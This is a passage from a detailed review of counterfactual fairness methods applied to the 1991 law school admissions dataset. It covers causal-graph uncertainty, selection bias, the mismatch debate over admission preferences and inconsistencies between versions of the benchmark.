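Kusner and colleagues' basic definition counts every effect of race as unfair, so it depends on the total effect and not on how that effect is divided among causal paths. For the Black student in the earlier example, with an LSAT score of 35 and a UGPA of 3.20, the Level 3 equations give a counterfactual LSAT score of 43.11 as a white student. If the graph also has an arrow from UGPA to LSAT, worth five LSAT points per grade point, the student's 0.36 rise in UGPA adds 1.80 points and the rest of the effect of race adds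 6.31. The total is still 8.11 points, so the counterfactual score is unchanged.

Adding an arrow from UGPA to LSAT does not change the Level 3 predictor's forecasts either, so long as the equations are linear and have the same slopes in every group. With the arrow, a student's new LSAT residual is the old one minus a multiple of the UGPA residual, so a linear regression on the two new residuals produces exactly the same forecasts as a regression on the two old ones.

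It can have one if the two scores are related differently in different groups. Fernandes Machado and colleagues developed a method, sequential transport, that allows for this by matching percentiles in the order the graph gives. With an arrow from UGPA to LSAT, it works as follows for a Black student.

1. Find the student's percentile for UGPA among Black students, and take the UGPA at the same percentile among white students.
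2. Find the student's percentile for LSAT among Black students with a similar UGPA.
3. Take the LSAT score at that percentile among white students whose UGPA is close to the one from step 1.

If the arrow runs the other way, the method starts with the LSAT. The table shows the method applied to the student with a score of 35, using Wightman's means and standard deviations and assuming bell curves. The correlations between UGPA and LSAT are invented values of 0.4 for Black students and 0.2 for white students.

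| Assumed arrow | LSAT as a white student | UGPA as a white student |
|---|---|---|
| UGPA → LSAT | 41.8 | 3.54 |
| LSAT → UGPA | 42.2 | 3.47 |
| None | 42.2 | 3.54 |

Even when one correlation is twice the other, the results from the three graphs differ by less than half an LSAT point and 0.07 grade points. If the correlations were equal, all three graphs would give the values in the last row.

The published results on the law school data also suggest that the choice can matter little. Fernandes Machado and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions, one with race and one without, to predict whether a student's FYA would be above the median. They computed white counterparts for 1,282 Black students in three ways. Sequential transport and the earlier method fairadapt both used the graph in which UGPA affects LSAT. The third, multivariate optimal transport, matches both scores at once without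 ordering them. The figures below are the average rise in the predicted probability when the white counterpart replaces the Black student.

| Forecast | Fairadapt | Multivariate transport | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 0.381 | 0.373 | 0.372 |
| Without race | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The three methods agree to within about one percentage point, and in all three, leaving out race roughly halves the unfairness. Two of the methods share a graph, and the averages would be similar under any of these graphs, because each method moves the Black students' scores until they are distributed like the white students' scores. This brings the counterparts' average forecast close to the average for real white students, so the agreement is weak evidence about individuals.

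Individual results can differ more. In a simulation, Fernandes Machado and colleagues took a person with a forecast of 18.2 per cent and computed a counterpart in the other group under each direction of one arrow. The counterpart's forecast was 61.4 per cent with one direction and 56.3 per cent with the other. In a second simulation, the two features were unrelated within each group, and adding a false arrow between them made almost no difference. This is expected, because people with similar values of one feature did not differ from the rest of their group on the other.

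### How LiNGAM chooses a direction

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* used LiNGAM to infer the arrows from the law school records, under the constraints that nothing in the graph affects race or sex and that FYA affects nothing. These constraints left only the direction between UGPA and LSAT to be inferred from the data.

The direction of the arrow between college record and test score cannot be determined from their correlation, because each predicts the other equally well. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) uses the prediction errors instead. Suppose a student's college record, x, and luck on the day of the test, e, are each either +1 or −1, and the test score is y = x + e. The score is then 2, 0 or −2.

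- Predicting y from x leaves the error e, which is +1 or −1 equally often whatever the value of x.
- Predicting x from y gives the line x = y/2. The error is 0 whenever y is 2 or −2, but it is +1 or −1 whenever y is 0.

In the second case, the size of the error depends on the variable used to predict. An equation with an independent error term would not produce that pattern, so LiNGAM draws the arrow from x to y. The method fails if x and e are both normally distributed, because the errors then look independent in both directions.

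LiNGAM assumes linear effects, non-Gaussian errors, and no hidden common cause of the two variables. The last assumption contradicts Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, in which unobserved knowledge affects both UGPA and LSAT. If that model were true, the two scores would still be correlated within each group, and LiNGAM would normally account for the correlation by adding a false arrow between them.

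The shapes of the distributions are also a problem. UGPA cannot exceed 4.0, the LSAT could not exceed 48, and admissions offices had already turned away many applicants with low scores. All three make the distributions less bell-shaped, regardless of which score affects the other. A direction that LiNGAM finds in these records might therefore reflect only the score limits and admissions decisions.

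The same paper partly tests what happens when counterfactuals are inaccurate. It builds "fair" intervals meant to contain a student's actual FYA 90 per cent of the time and to stay the same if the student's race changed. The mismatch between each student's intervals before and after that change, measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), averaged 0.405 for ordinary intervals and 0 for fair ones. When random noise was added to the background terms used for the counterfactuals, the average for fair intervals rose to between 0.03 and 0.04. The method thus tolerates small random errors, but the test does not cover the effect of a wrong equation, which could shift a whole group's scores in the same direction.

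### Working without a single trusted graph

*When Worlds Collide* uses a penalty to make forecasts roughly fair under several causal models at once. The penalty applies during training whenever a student's forecast differs too much from the forecast for the same student's counterpart under any of the models. For the student with a score of 35, the additive model's counterpart scores about 43.1 and the multiplicative model's about 44.7, so the forecast would have to be nearly the same for all three versions of the student. The penalty covers only the models included, and including many conflicting models pushes the forecast towards giving everyone the same grade.

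Kilbertus and colleagues (2019) kept the graph fixed but supposed that an unmeasured cause links the background terms, as family money might if it pays for both a better college education and test coaching. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) describes their method as varying the strength of that link and bounding how unfair the forecast could become. In the linear law school equations with equal slopes, such a link does no harm as long as it is unrelated to race, because the estimated residuals are still combinations of the true error terms, which race does not affect. It can do harm when relationships are curved, when slopes differ between groups, or when the hidden cause is itself related to race.

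Valério and colleagues treat the graph as uncertain. They resample the data many times, run a search algorithm on each sample, and collect every graph that fits. They then compute counterfactuals under each graph and report how much the assessment of a predictor's fairness varies. Researchers can narrow the search by forbidding arrows or by specifying which variables come first.

An experiment on synthetic data shows how much one prohibited arrow can matter. The data had a protected attribute and two other features, and a logistic regression made predictions from the other two.

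| What the researchers told the algorithm | Unfavourable forecasts that became favourable when the attribute changed | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0 to 60% |
| The attribute comes first | 57.9% | 50 to 66.7% |
| The attribute does not affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

A reader would judge the predictor unfair from the second row and fair from the third, even though both intervals are fairly narrow. A narrow interval therefore shows that the graphs give similar results once the researchers have imposed their restrictions, but not that the restrictions are right.

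Valério and colleagues used US census records and COMPAS, a set of Florida court records for predicting reoffending, rather than the law school data. In the census records, the algorithm found no clear sign of discrimination until the researchers specified that sex, race, age and native country come first in the causal order. It then found unfairness to women with high confidence. In COMPAS, with race, age and sex placed first, changing a defendant's race from white to Black turned 27 to 42 per cent of forecasts of no reoffending into forecasts of reoffending, depending on the predictor.

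For the law school columns, a similar ordering, with race and sex first and affecting all three scores and FYA last, allows only 12 graphs. There are three options for UGPA and LSAT (an arrow either way or none), and each of these two scores may or may not affect FYA. But the search assumes that there are no hidden causes, so none of the 12 is Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model. It also assumes that the data were not filtered by who could enter them, but they include only students whom a law school had already admitted.

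FairPFN is an attempt to do without a causal graph. Robertson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.5 million artificial causal models. From each model, they generated data in which a protected attribute affected the outcome, then generated the outcome again with the attribute's outgoing arrows removed. The network learned to predict the second outcome from the first set of data. A user gives it a table and specifies which column is protected.

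On the law school data, the average effect of race on the network's forecasts was below 0.01, and changing a student's race never moved the forecast probability by as much as 0.05. However, Robertson and colleagues calculated these figures using counterfactual students generated from their own graph with the two added arrows. They also trained the network only on models in which nothing affects the protected attribute. On artificial data in which something did affect it, the network behaved like an ordinary predictor. When they used the network to remove the effect of race from the law school forecasts, the forecasts became more closely correlated with sex than an ordinary predictor's were.

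In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) focus less on choosing a graph than on what an institution may claim from one. They ran three search algorithms on the census records. The first found a direct path from sex to income and several indirect ones. The second also found the direct path from sex but found no path from race. The third could confirm only a path from marital status. An auditor who had run only the second might report that race does not affect income, but the analysis would show only that one algorithm found no such path in one set of columns.

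Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a "Causal Card" to each claim, listing its assumptions and omissions and classifying it as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. On the law school data, the claim that race affects FYA through the LSAT would be assumption-sensitive, since it holds in Robertson and colleagues' 2025 graph but fails in both of Kusner and colleagues' graphs. The claim that race affects LSAT scores would look stable, but only because nearly everyone who models these data starts by assuming it. Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for deciding which rival graphs to consider, and they have not tested whether the cards change what auditors decide. Still, classifying claims one at a time suits these data better than accepting or rejecting a whole graph.

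### What the records can rule out

A missing arrow often implies that two variables are unrelated once certain others are fixed, and records can show that this is false. If the Level 3 graph had independent error terms, LSAT and FYA would be unrelated among students of the same race and sex. Wightman's figures imply that the gaps between Black and white students would produce an overall correlation of only about 0.1 between LSAT and law grades. The Council found a correlation of 0.41 between LSAT and FYA, so an arrow or a hidden cause must also connect them.

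The records are much less informative about the directions of the arrows. Valério and colleagues give the example of a chain, A → B → C, which implies that A and C are unrelated once B is fixed. Reversing both arrows, or having B affect both A and C, implies the same thing. The direction between UGPA and LSAT is similarly ambiguous when race and sex affect both. A researcher can describe any set of records by giving the distribution of UGPA and then the distribution of LSAT at each UGPA, or by starting with the LSAT. Both descriptions fit the records perfectly, so choosing a direction requires an extra assumption such as LiNGAM's.

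The records cannot show what the hidden "knowledge" variable in the Level 2 model represents. It is whatever UGPA, LSAT and FYA have in common after the model removes the effects of race and sex, which could include study habits, family money or practice at taking exams. Kusner and colleagues assume that this trait has the same average in every group, but the scores cannot be used to test that assumption because each score's equation has its own weight for each race. If the groups did differ in the trait, a model that allowed for the difference would fit equally well, with its race weights adjusted to compensate. Its estimates of knowledge would then differ on average between groups, and so would forecasts based on them.

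## Whether data on enrolled students can answer a question about applicants

Kusner and colleagues assume that average knowledge is the same in every racial group. Even if that were true of everyone who applies to law school, it could be false of the students in the data, because admissions offices chose them. The fairness papers describe a school deciding whom to admit, but the data omit applicants whom every school rejected and those who turned down their offers. The data also omit students who did not agree to release their grades.

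### How admission links unrelated traits

Suppose a school judges applicants on their LSAT score and on a score, E, for everything else in the file, such as references and essays, which the dataset does not record. Among applicants, the two scores are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The school admits anyone whose LSAT and E add up to at least 1, which is about 24 per cent of applicants.

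An applicant with an LSAT of 0 needs an E of at least 1 to get in, and those admitted have an average E of 1.53. An applicant with an LSAT of 2 can get in with an E as low as −1, and those admitted have an average E of 0.29. LSAT and E have a correlation of −0.62 among admitted students only because the school turned away the applicants who were weak on both measures.

This matters for forecasts if E affects law school grades. In the table, each unit of LSAT or E raises the first-year average (FYA) by 0.5, an invented figure.

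| LSAT | Average E, all applicants | Average E, admitted | Expected FYA, all applicants | Expected FYA, admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.53 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

A formula fitted to the admitted students would predict a grade of 0.76 for an applicant with an LSAT of 0, although applicants with that score would earn 0 on average. It would also understate the test's usefulness, because a two-unit difference in LSAT corresponds to a difference of 0.38 in grades among admitted students and 1.00 among applicants. This may partly explain the modest correlation of 0.41 that the Council found between LSAT and FYA.

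Selection also links the unrecorded traits to race if race affects LSAT scores. Suppose group 1 scores 1.5 units lower than group 0 because of unequal schooling, and the groups are otherwise identical. If the school applies the same admission cutoff to both, it admits only about 4 per cent of group 1. Those students average 1.53 on E, while admitted students in group 0 average 0.92. The same two averages hold for the background term of the LSAT, the part of the score that group membership did not affect.

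The Level 3 method would miss this. It subtracts each group's average, so it treats the average admitted student in group 1 as equal to the average admitted student in group 0. It would also underestimate the effect of group membership, because the LSAT gap between the admitted groups is 0.88, while the true effect is 1.5.

Admission preferences change the result. If the school lowers the admission cutoff for group 1 by 1.5, members of both groups need the same combination of E and background term to get in. The admitted groups then have equal averages on both, the gap in their scores is 1.5, and the Level 3 counterfactuals are correct. The correction is too small if the preference is less than 1.5 and too large if it is more. Law schools used preferences in 1991. Ramsey notes in the introduction to Wightman's report that an American Bar Association standard adopted in 1981 required every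 approved law school to take concrete steps to increase the number of minority lawyers. The benchmark file doesn't record how large the preferences were, so it can't be used to determine whether the Level 3 correction is too small or too large.

### The case against independent background terms

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) develops the problem into a general objection to an assumption called ignorability, with the law school task as its running example. Ignorability means that the scores people would have had under each value of the protected attribute are unrelated to the value they actually have. A randomised trial makes this true by assigning treatments by lottery. A structural causal model implies it whenever the background terms are independent and nothing in the model causes the attribute or shares a cause with it.

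Applied to sex, ignorability means that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT, and as a group they would have had the same scores as the women who actually applied. Fawkes and colleagues find this hard to believe in a society that discourages women from legal careers. They point out that most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades to compare.

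Their formal argument grants ignorability for the whole population, where birth sex is close to a lottery, and asks what happens when only some people enter the data. They prove that a model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals only if ignorability still holds among the people selected. Write S = 1 for a person who is in the data and S(a) for whether that person would be in the data if the attribute were a. The requirement is then

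P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

The left side is the chance that women with a given record enter the data, divided by the rate for all women. The right side is the chance that these same women would have entered the data had they been men, divided by the rate for all men. The two sides must be equal for every possible record.

A census meets the requirement because it includes everyone, and a random sample meets it because selection doesn't depend on sex or scores. Law school data are neither, so the requirement could hold only if the effects of sex on selection happened to balance exactly. Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect that. There is some reason to expect partial balancing for race, since schools use admission preferences to offset part of the gap in scores, but an exact balance would still be a coincidence.

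Fawkes and colleagues also derive a test that can sometimes prove the assumption false. It does so for the US census extract, because anyone in the census who met the extract's rules was certain to be included. For the law school data, the assumption fails if women with some particular record had more than a 79 per cent chance of being in the file, according to the calculation in the paper's appendix (the main text gives 75 per cent). So high a chance is unlikely, because no scores guaranteed a place and the benchmark file covers only a little over half of the students who started law school that autumn. The test therefore cannot show whether the assumption holds for these data, and Fawkes and colleagues stress that passing it would not be evidence for the assumption.

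These results cover sex but not race. Fawkes and colleagues exclude race because they think ignorability fails for it even at birth, when a child's race is already correlated with the family's education, income and neighbourhood. The case against the law school models is therefore at least as strong for race, but it depends on that judgement about society rather than on the theorem.

If the assumption fails, a forecast that is fair under the fitted model satisfies demographic parity among the people in the data but has no further causal guarantee. A forecast that is fair under the true model need not satisfy demographic parity. In the example with a single admission bar, a forecast based on the true background term would be higher on average for admitted students in group 1, because they had to be stronger to get in. Equalising the two groups' forecasts would erase that difference.

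Fawkes and colleagues consider two ways to reinterpret the counterfactuals and reject both. A researcher could limit the comparison to people who would have reached law school whichever sex they were, but nobody can identify them. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients die during a trial, because they cannot tell who would have survived under both treatments. A researcher could instead imagine that a person's sex changes at the moment of application, but then the LSAT and UGPA stay the same and the model's main calculation becomes pointless.

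### Silva's response

Silva recommends the paper and agrees that selection bias is extremely important. But Silva again denies that modellers must protect every cause of a protected attribute, and so would let them use a causal graph in which ignorability fails. This argument defends the definition but not the law school models, because both models assume that the background terms are unrelated to race and sex.

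The two sides also disagree about an invented applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. Fawkes and colleagues argue that anyone who applies to law school despite such a disability is probably exceptional. A model fitted to applicants would compare this person with an average applicant who has no disability, which seems unfair.

Silva replies with an example of two candidates who have the same score, only one of whom has the disability. Silva assumes that nobody would score lower without the disability than with it. The disabled candidate would then score at least as well as the other if neither had the disability, and also if both had it. A forecast that rises with a candidate's score in each case must rank the disabled candidate at least as high, so counterfactual fairness does recognise the achievement.

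Silva is right about the ranking, but Fawkes and colleagues object to how much credit the candidate gets. In the single-bar example, the average admitted student in group 1 has an LSAT of 0.03. The Level 3 method estimates that this student would have scored 0.92 in group 0, but the true figure is 1.53. The method therefore adjusts the score in the right direction, but by only about three-fifths of the correct amount.

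LSAT scores for all applicants, including those rejected, would help a school estimate the effect of race on scores before selection, but they would not correct the prediction of FYA, because rejected applicants have no law school grades.

### First-year grades as positions within a school

The outcome is also hard to compare across law schools, because each school graded only its own students and schools used different scales. Wightman converted final law grades to a common scale by giving every school an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but warned that this hides differences between schools. An average student at one school gets the same 0 as an average student at another, even if one school is much more rigorous.

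Wightman describes final grades, but Clydesdale describes law grades in general the same way. Sander (2005) notes in *Mismeasuring the Mismatch* that all the datasets used in that research standardise grades within each school, which makes the grade more like a class rank. The benchmark's FYA is therefore almost certainly a within-school score too.

The average standardised grade is 0 at every school, so students with the same standardised grade can be very different. Wightman sorted the law schools into six clusters by size, cost, selectivity, faculty-student ratio, minority share, and median LSAT and UGPA. *Why Affirmative Action Does Not Cause Black Students To Fail the Bar* (Ho, 2005) reports that students in the top cluster scored on average five points higher on the LSAT than students elsewhere and had a UGPA of 3.5 rather than 3.2.

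Wightman therefore built an adjusted measure, adapting a method that other researchers had used for college courses of unequal difficulty.

1. Fit one formula that predicts standardised grades from LSAT and UGPA, using students from all schools.
2. Average the predictions for the students at each school.
3. Add that average to the standardised grade of every student at the school.

If the average prediction at a school is 0.1, each of its students gains 0.1, and if the average is −0.2, each loses 0.2. Sander's comparison with class rank would not fit grades adjusted this way, so the benchmark's FYA probably lacks the adjustment. Adding it would be a doubtful improvement for fairness research because it would build LSAT and UGPA into the outcome. Any bias against Black students in those measures would then lower the adjusted grades of everyone at schools with many Black students.

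The usual causal graph has no variable for the school a student attended. Suppose the average LSAT is 40 at one school and 32 at another, and a student's FYA is 0.05 times the difference between their LSAT and their school's average. A student with a score of 36 would have an FYA of −0.2 at the first school and 0.2 at the second. A model without a variable for school would predict the same FYA at both.

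Race also affects which school a student attends. If an admission preference moves a Black student from the second school to the first, the student's FYA falls by 0.4 even if the student learns just as much. That fall would appear in Kusner and colleagues' graphs as a direct effect of race on FYA. The researchers interpret such effects as products of social bias, but this fall would come from a policy meant to help Black students.

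### The dispute over mismatch

Legal scholars have used the same study to argue about how race, school and grades are connected. Richard Sander, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed in a 2004 article that admission preferences reduce Black students' chances of becoming lawyers. Under this "mismatch hypothesis", preferences place Black students among better-prepared classmates, where they get low grades, learn less and more often fail the bar examination.

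Sander treated Black students as the group that received preferences and white students as the control group. Sander's regression predicted bar passage from law grades, school tier (the six clusters, treated as levels of prestige), LSAT, UGPA, sex and race. Sander reported that Black students were four times as likely as white students to fail the bar exam on the first attempt, and that entry credentials explained only about half of the gap in bar results. About half of Black students had grades in the bottom tenth of their class. Black and white students with the same law grades, credentials and school tier had almost identical bar results, so Sander inferred that low grades caused by preferences explained the rest of the gap.

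Ho objected that this regression holds law grades constant although the school's tier affects them. Doing so is like estimating the effect of smoking on death while holding lung health constant, which leaves out one of the main ways smoking kills. Ho also pointed out that every school in the study practised some form of affirmative action, so the data cannot show what would happen without it. At most they can show the effect of attending a higher-tier school.

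To estimate that effect, Ho compared students at schools in neighbouring tiers who had the same race, sex and LSAT score, and the same UGPA to a tenth of a point. For Black students, none of the five comparisons showed a detectable difference in bar passage. The main weakness is that the matched groups were small, ranging from 29 to 247 Black students. If the students in each comparison were split evenly between tiers and about 78 per cent passed, the margin of error would be roughly 30 percentage points for the smallest group and 10 for the largest. Ho anticipated this objection, noting that most of the estimates were close to zero. That is some evidence against a large effect but little against a moderate one.

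Sander answered with a path model of first-time bar passage among 1,255 Black students. A path model is a set of linked regressions, one for each arrow in a causal graph. All effects here are in standard deviations.

| Path | Effect |
|---|---|
| Higher tier → bar passage, directly | 0.122 |
| Higher tier → law grades | −0.555 |
| Law grades → bar passage | 0.351 |
| Higher tier → law grades → bar passage | −0.555 × 0.351 = −0.195 |
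| Total effect of a higher tier | −0.073 |

On these figures, the harm done by lower grades slightly outweighs the benefit of a more prestigious school. In a rejoinder, *Affirmative Action's Affirmative Actions* (2005), Ho noted that the total effect in such a model is the effect of tier when grades are left out of the regression, which was the estimate Ho had asked for. Ho also noticed that Sander had changed the outcome from the one used in the 2004 article, which was whether a student ever passed. For that outcome, Ho found no effect of tier in the path model.

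Ho estimated the effect of tier on first-time bar passage at about 2.4 percentage points, plus or minus 2.5 at the 99 per cent confidence level, and called it indistinguishable from zero. Ho describes the effect as an increase, though Sander's coefficients imply a decrease. At the 95 per cent level, which Ho used for the matched comparisons, the margin would be about 1.9 points and the interval would exclude zero. The effect would still be far too small to explain the racial gap in bar results, which Ho puts at up to 21 points among students with similar entry credentials.

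Sander's better argument was that, of two students matched on scores, the one at the more selective school probably had a stronger file in other ways, because most applicants go to the most elite school that accepts them. The earlier example of selection shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a selective school takes everyone whose LSAT and E add up to at least 2, and another school takes those whose sum is between 1 and 2. Among students with an LSAT of 1, those at the selective school average 1.53 on E and those at the other average 0.46. If the two groups then do equally well on the bar, the selective school may have held its students back.

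Sander added that the tiers overlap in prestige, so students matched across neighbouring tiers tend to attend very similar schools. Ho answered that badly measured tiers and unrecorded differences would also undermine Sander's own regression. Ho is right, but this leaves both estimates in doubt, and Ho accepts that neither side's estimates are credible if matched students were not assigned to schools almost at random.

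Ayres and Brooks (2005), in *Does Affirmative Action Reduce the Number of Black Lawyers?*, tried to reduce the hidden differences between students. They measured each student's tier relative to the median tier of white students with similar credentials. They also separately analysed students admitted to their first-choice school, who at least had that result in common, though an unambitious first choice is easier to get into. Ayres and Brooks agreed that Black students' low average grades were a serious problem but concluded that Sander's data did not make a strong case that preferences reduce the number of Black lawyers. Ho objected that their relative-tier measure still relies on extrapolation, because some students in one tier have no real counterparts in another.

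In *Mismatch in Law School*, Rothstein and Yoon (2006) found that Black students got better jobs after graduation than white students with similar entry credentials, the opposite of what mismatch predicts. They found that any harmful effects on graduation and bar passage were confined to the fifth of students with the weakest credentials, and warned that selection bias could distort the results for that group.

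The hypothetical admission rule shows why the bias would be worst there. Suppose the admission threshold is 1 for white applicants and −0.5 for Black applicants.

| LSAT | Average E, admitted white students | Average E, admitted Black students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.37 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

White students with low scores got in only if the rest of their file was outstanding. They would probably do better than Black students with the same scores even if attending a selective school harmed nobody. Among students with high scores, the difference is small and the comparison is fairer.

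The evidence therefore counts against Sander's original claim that mismatch explains most of the racial gap in bar results, but it does not rule out that mismatch does some harm to the students with the weakest credentials. Ho's criticism of controlling for law grades also applies to the benchmark. Enrolment, like law grades, is partly a consequence of race and test scores, and because the dataset contains only enrolled students, any analysis of it controls for enrolment.

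The legal scholars also had much more information than the fairness researchers. In a longer analysis, Ho matched students on more than 170 variables and still had to assume that these captured every important difference. Kusner and colleagues' causal models have four recorded variables besides FYA.

### Whether first-year grades are the right target

An admissions office might want to forecast FYA to rank its own applicants or to raise its average FYA. A within-school measure is suitable for ranking, but the office would need a formula fitted to its own students or one that compares each applicant's scores with those of likely classmates, and the benchmark contains neither. The office cannot raise its average FYA by choosing applicants with high forecasts, because standardising FYA within each school makes the average 0 whomever it admits.

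FYA can mislead the office if it wants to know who will become a successful lawyer. Sander and Ho agree that a given student tends to get lower grades at a more selective school, but Ho found no corresponding drop in bar passage. Rothstein and Yoon's finding about jobs also suggests that a low class rank need not mean poor prospects. Grades do help predict bar results, but a student in the bottom quarter of one school may have better prospects than a student in the middle of another, and the office cannot tell this from FYA alone.

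This gives fairness researchers a reason to distrust FYA even if grading is unbiased. Suppose Black and white students have equal ability and receive equal treatment in class, but preferences place Black students in more competitive schools. Their average FYA will be lower. The Level 2 and Level 3 predictors remove this difference from the forecast. That may well be desirable, but a school would be wrong to treat the difference as evidence of biased grading.

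### How far a class from 1991 informs admissions now

Silva criticises Fawkes and colleagues for not going far enough, because selection also changes between when the data are collected and when the forecast is used. The law school data are an extreme case. Enrolment was changing rapidly even in the years around 1991. Figures that Ramsey gives in Wightman's report imply that minority students' share of enrolment at approved law schools rose from about 12 per cent in 1988–89 to about 20 per cent in 1995–96.

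Admission rules have changed more fundamentally since then. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The students in the benchmark entered under the kind of preferences the Court rejected. In the invented example, admitted Black students with an LSAT of 0 average 0.51 on E when the bar for them is −0.5, and 1.53 when it is 1 for everyone. The same LSAT score would therefore go with better first-year grades after the change, and a formula fitted to the old class would underestimate those students' grades.

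The make-up of the student body may also differ today from that of the 1991 class. Rothstein and Yoon (2008), in *Affirmative Action in Law School Admissions*, simulated admissions under race-blind rules and found that the number of Black law students would fall dramatically, especially at the most selective schools. The rules would exclude many Black students who could have succeeded, far more than would pass the bar because they had avoided a mismatch. A simulation cannot show how schools and applicants responded to the 2023 ruling, but this one suggests that the relation between race, school and grades in the 1991 class is a poor guide to today's.

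A law school would also find the fair forecasts hard to defend under the 2023 ruling, because the Level 3 predictor uses each applicant's race. The unaware predictor does not use race, but Kusner and colleagues set out to show that it was unfair.

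## Whether papers that name this dataset use the same data and task

Some fairness papers use the name "Law School" for data that include rejected applicants, who are missing from the 1991 study. A benchmark score listed under that name may therefore concern enrolled students or applicants, and either the class of 1991 or people who applied more than twenty years later. The task may be to predict grades, bar results or admission.

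### Five files with one name

Kusner and colleagues' file has 21,790 students, and its outcome is first-year average grade (FYA). Later papers that appear to use the same file report 21,791 or 21,792 rows, a difference too small to matter. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* describes a version with 20,798 students and 12 columns, whose main task is to predict who passes the bar examination. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (Do, Putzel and colleagues, 2022) uses a third extract of the 1991 study to predict law school grades. Its method penalises a model for giving different predictions to students of different races who earned similar grades.

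The other two files are unrelated to the 1991 study. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, re-encode people's records so that their race is hard to recover. They test the method on applications to 25 law schools, which a project called SEAPHE obtained. Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Fairness*, give large language models a definition of fairness and ask them to classify people accordingly. Their Law School data, known as MyLSN, come from a website where applicants post their own scores and results.

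| Version | Records | Who is in it | Outcome | Race coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues | 21,790 | Students who entered law school in 1991 | FYA | Several groups, including white, Black, Asian and Mexican |
| *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* | 20,798 | 1991 entrants with a bar result | Passing the bar | White or non-white |
| Do and colleagues | 22,407 | 1991 entrants | Law school grade average | White, Black, Asian or other |
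| Balunović and colleagues | 86,022, from over 100,000 | Applications to 25 law schools, 2005 to 2007 | A yes-or-no label, 27% yes | White or non-white |
| Chhikara and colleagues | 19,789 | Self-reported applications, 2013 to 2019 | Acceptance | African American or not |

Balunović and colleagues cite Wightman's study as the source of the SEAPHE data, but that study was published in 1998 and cannot describe applications made in 2005. The rest of their description shows that they used the SEAPHE data. They kept each applicant's LSAT score, UGPA and the school applied to, with schools ranked by admission rate. Favourable labels make up 27 per cent of rows, which would fit offers of admission but is far too low for bar passage. Their table of label rates also mistakenly prints the same rates by group for Law School and for a set of US census records. These rates average to the printed total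 only for Law School, so the census row is probably wrong.

Chhikara and colleagues do not attribute their data to Wightman, but they introduce the file as a widely recognised benchmark, although it was the 1991 data that gained that recognition. Applicants choose whether to post on the website, so those who do may differ from applicants in general.

The LSAT column is the quickest way to tell the files apart, because only the 1991 class has scores on the old scale, which had a maximum of 48.

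The applicant files are better suited to questions about who gets in. Neither has law school grades, so neither can replace the 1991 data for predicting FYA. Each row in these files is an application, so someone who applied to six schools can appear six times.

### What the copies leave out

The Council's study recorded far more than any of the benchmark files contain. The version in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* has 12 columns, and Kusner and colleagues used five of them. The other seven are family income, the law school's cluster, full-time or part-time status, cumulative law grades, class rank by tenths in the first and third years, and the bar result.

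Researchers could use two of these columns, both already in the longer file, to examine objections to the causal models. They could use family income to compare Black and white students from similarly well-off families, and the school's cluster to check how much of the racial gap in FYA arises because Black and white students attended different kinds of school.

Researchers mostly get the data from one another. Fabris and colleagues list the link to the dataset as "not available". The survey, which includes only publicly available datasets, links to a copy in its authors' code repository. Do and colleagues publish the data with their code, and the R package qeML contains another copy.

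The meaning of some columns has become uncertain. qeML's help page, *Law School Admissions Data* (2023), warns that the "age" column apparently holds the year of birth, so that 69 means 1969. It also describes a school's cluster as its reputed quality, which is Sander's reading of the clusters, not Wightman's. The survey calls the cluster column "tier" without further explanation. The survey also says the full-time column shows whether the student will work full-time or part-time. Do and colleagues take what seems to be the same column to mean full-time or part-time study, which is more plausible for a law school record.

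The number of students can be uncertain even within one paper. In their appendix, Do and colleagues start from 22,407 records, keep 22,368 complete ones and define four racial groups. Their main table has 20,715 students and five groups, and they do not explain the difference.

The appendix may also misclassify some students. Wightman's table of bar examinees is 85.0 per cent white, 5.9 per cent Black, 4.1 per cent Asian American, and 5.0 per cent Hispanic or American Indian. The appendix has similar shares of Black and Asian students, at 6 and 4 per cent, but it has 88.2 per cent white students and only 1.8 per cent "other". The most likely explanation is that about 3 per cent of all students are labelled white in the extract but Hispanic or American Indian in Wightman's table.

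How a paper groups students by race changes the size of the gap that a fair method has to correct. On Wightman's averages, white examinees scored 8.1 points higher on the LSAT than Black examinees, but only 5.0 points higher than all non-white examinees combined. If a researcher codes race as white or non-white and applies the Level 3 correction, Black students would have an average residual of −3.1 and Asian American students +3.6. The forecasts could pass a test that compares white with non-white students and still rank Black students well below Asian American students on average.

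### First or eventual pass

Candidates can retake the bar examination, and the Council followed the 1991 class through up to five sittings. A column called "passed the bar" can therefore record either the first attempt or the final result. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* defines its label as passing on the first try, while the descriptions by Fabris and colleagues and by qeML mention passing without specifying an attempt. The pass rates show which result the survey's file records.

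| Students | Passed first time (Wightman) | Passed eventually (Wightman) | "Passed" in the survey's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| White | 91.9% | 96.7% | 92.1% |

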